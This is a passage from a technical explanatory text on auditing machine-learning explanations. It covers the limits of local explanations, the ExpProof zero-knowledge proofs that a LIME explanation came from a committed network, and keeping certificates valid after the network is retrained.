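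The region an explanation covers can be tiny when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the network gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either is wrong on at least a sixth of the points in its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 features, that limit is less than a billionth of the population.

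This example is artificial, and real explanations may cover more people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that rules that hold over a box can be audited for tables with few features, but that explanations of images are usually far too local. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even letting auditors choose the inputs would help, because they could place hundreds of queries inside one region.

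The result is also a reason to use a single surrogate for the whole population. If every applicant receives the same tree, the region is the entire domain and λ is 1, so every decision tests that tree. A few hundred random decisions then give a useful estimate of the tree's fidelity. The estimate doesn't show that the owner is honest, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing such an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

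### Proving a computation without revealing the weights

An owner who refuses to publish a network's weights can still prove statements about them. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools for this. A commitment is a short string computed from the weights that reveals nothing about them. No other weights match it, so the owner can't swap models later. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a computation on secret data was correct without seeing the data.

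The owner, say a bank, publishes a commitment to its network once. For each applicant, it returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed network. LIME relies on random samples, and a dishonest bank could choose ones that suit it. To prevent this, the bank and the applicant each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the samples. The proof covers the network's output on each sample and the linear model fitted to those outputs.

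Repeating the fitting inside the proof would take a lot of computation, so the bank supplies extra numbers from which the checker can calculate a lower bound on the fitting error of any linear model. If the reported model's error is close to that bound, the model is close to optimal. Like the multipliers in Marabou's proofs, these numbers are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

Yadav and colleagues used small networks with two layers of 16 neurons and drew 300 samples per explanation. A proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. In standard LIME, the samples may all fall in one class if the applicant is far from the decision boundary, so they also tried a version that first searches for a nearby input with a different class. That version took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check. The cryptographic software can't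 handle floating-point numbers, so they rounded the weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%. The proof is about this rounded network, so the bank must also use the rounded network for its decisions.

Such a proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but the explanation can still be unfaithful. Suppose the published procedure is to query the four corners of the square and fit a small tree. The owner of the toy network could prove in zero knowledge that the toy tree came from this procedure, yet the tree would still disagree with the network elsewhere in the square. Yadav and colleagues also point out that their method can't prevent an owner from training a biased network to produce innocent-looking explanations.

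Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover equivalence too. The owner could publish a surrogate, let outsiders draw a fresh random sample, and prove the committed network's answers on it. ExpProof already proves 300 answers per explanation, as many as the earlier test for 1% disagreement required. For equivalence on every input, the owner would have to prove in zero knowledge that a checker accepts a solver's proof. This would probably take far more computation, since the Marabou proofs had about 13,000 leaves each on average.

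### After the network changes

A certificate covers one set of weights, and owners often retrain or fine-tune their networks. Suppose retraining changes the toy network's weight of −2 to −1.4. The network still gives the right class at all four corners, so testing the corners reveals no problem. But at (0.8, 0.8) the score is now 1.1 − 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.26. The network therefore gives class 1 where the toy tree gives class 0, so the certificate for the corner boxes no longer holds.

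A smaller change to the network may leave the claim true but still require a new proof. Changing the weight to −1.9 gives the network *N*′, and the tree remains correct on the corner boxes. But in the second leaf of the earlier proof, the first inequality becomes −0.9*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂ ≤ −1.15. Adding the other two inequalities no longer cancels *x*₁ and *x*₂, so a checker that requires them to cancel rejects the proof until someone changes the multipliers of those two inequalities from 1 to 0.9.

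A retrained network doesn't always have to be certified from scratch. Differential verification, which tracks the difference between two similar networks, suits fine-tuned copies well. On the corner boxes, the scores of *N* and *N*′ differ by at most 0.1 near (1, 1), where the score of *N* is at least 0.35 below the threshold. They differ by at most 0.02 near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the score of *N* is at least 0.05 above the threshold, and they are equal near (0, 0). These differences are too small to change any class, so the tree's certificate carries over to *N*′. The method fails if the old network's score is too close to a threshold somewhere in the domain, or if retraining changes the scores too much.

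Outsiders may not know that the model has been updated. Yadav and colleagues list changing the model after an audit among the ways to manipulate explanations, and the 2021 fairwashing experiments suggest that an old surrogate can keep high fidelity to a new model. Outsiders can detect the change if the certificate includes a commitment to the weights. After retraining, the owner can't produce valid proofs for the new network under the old commitment and has to publish a new commitment, which anyone can compare with the one in the certificate.
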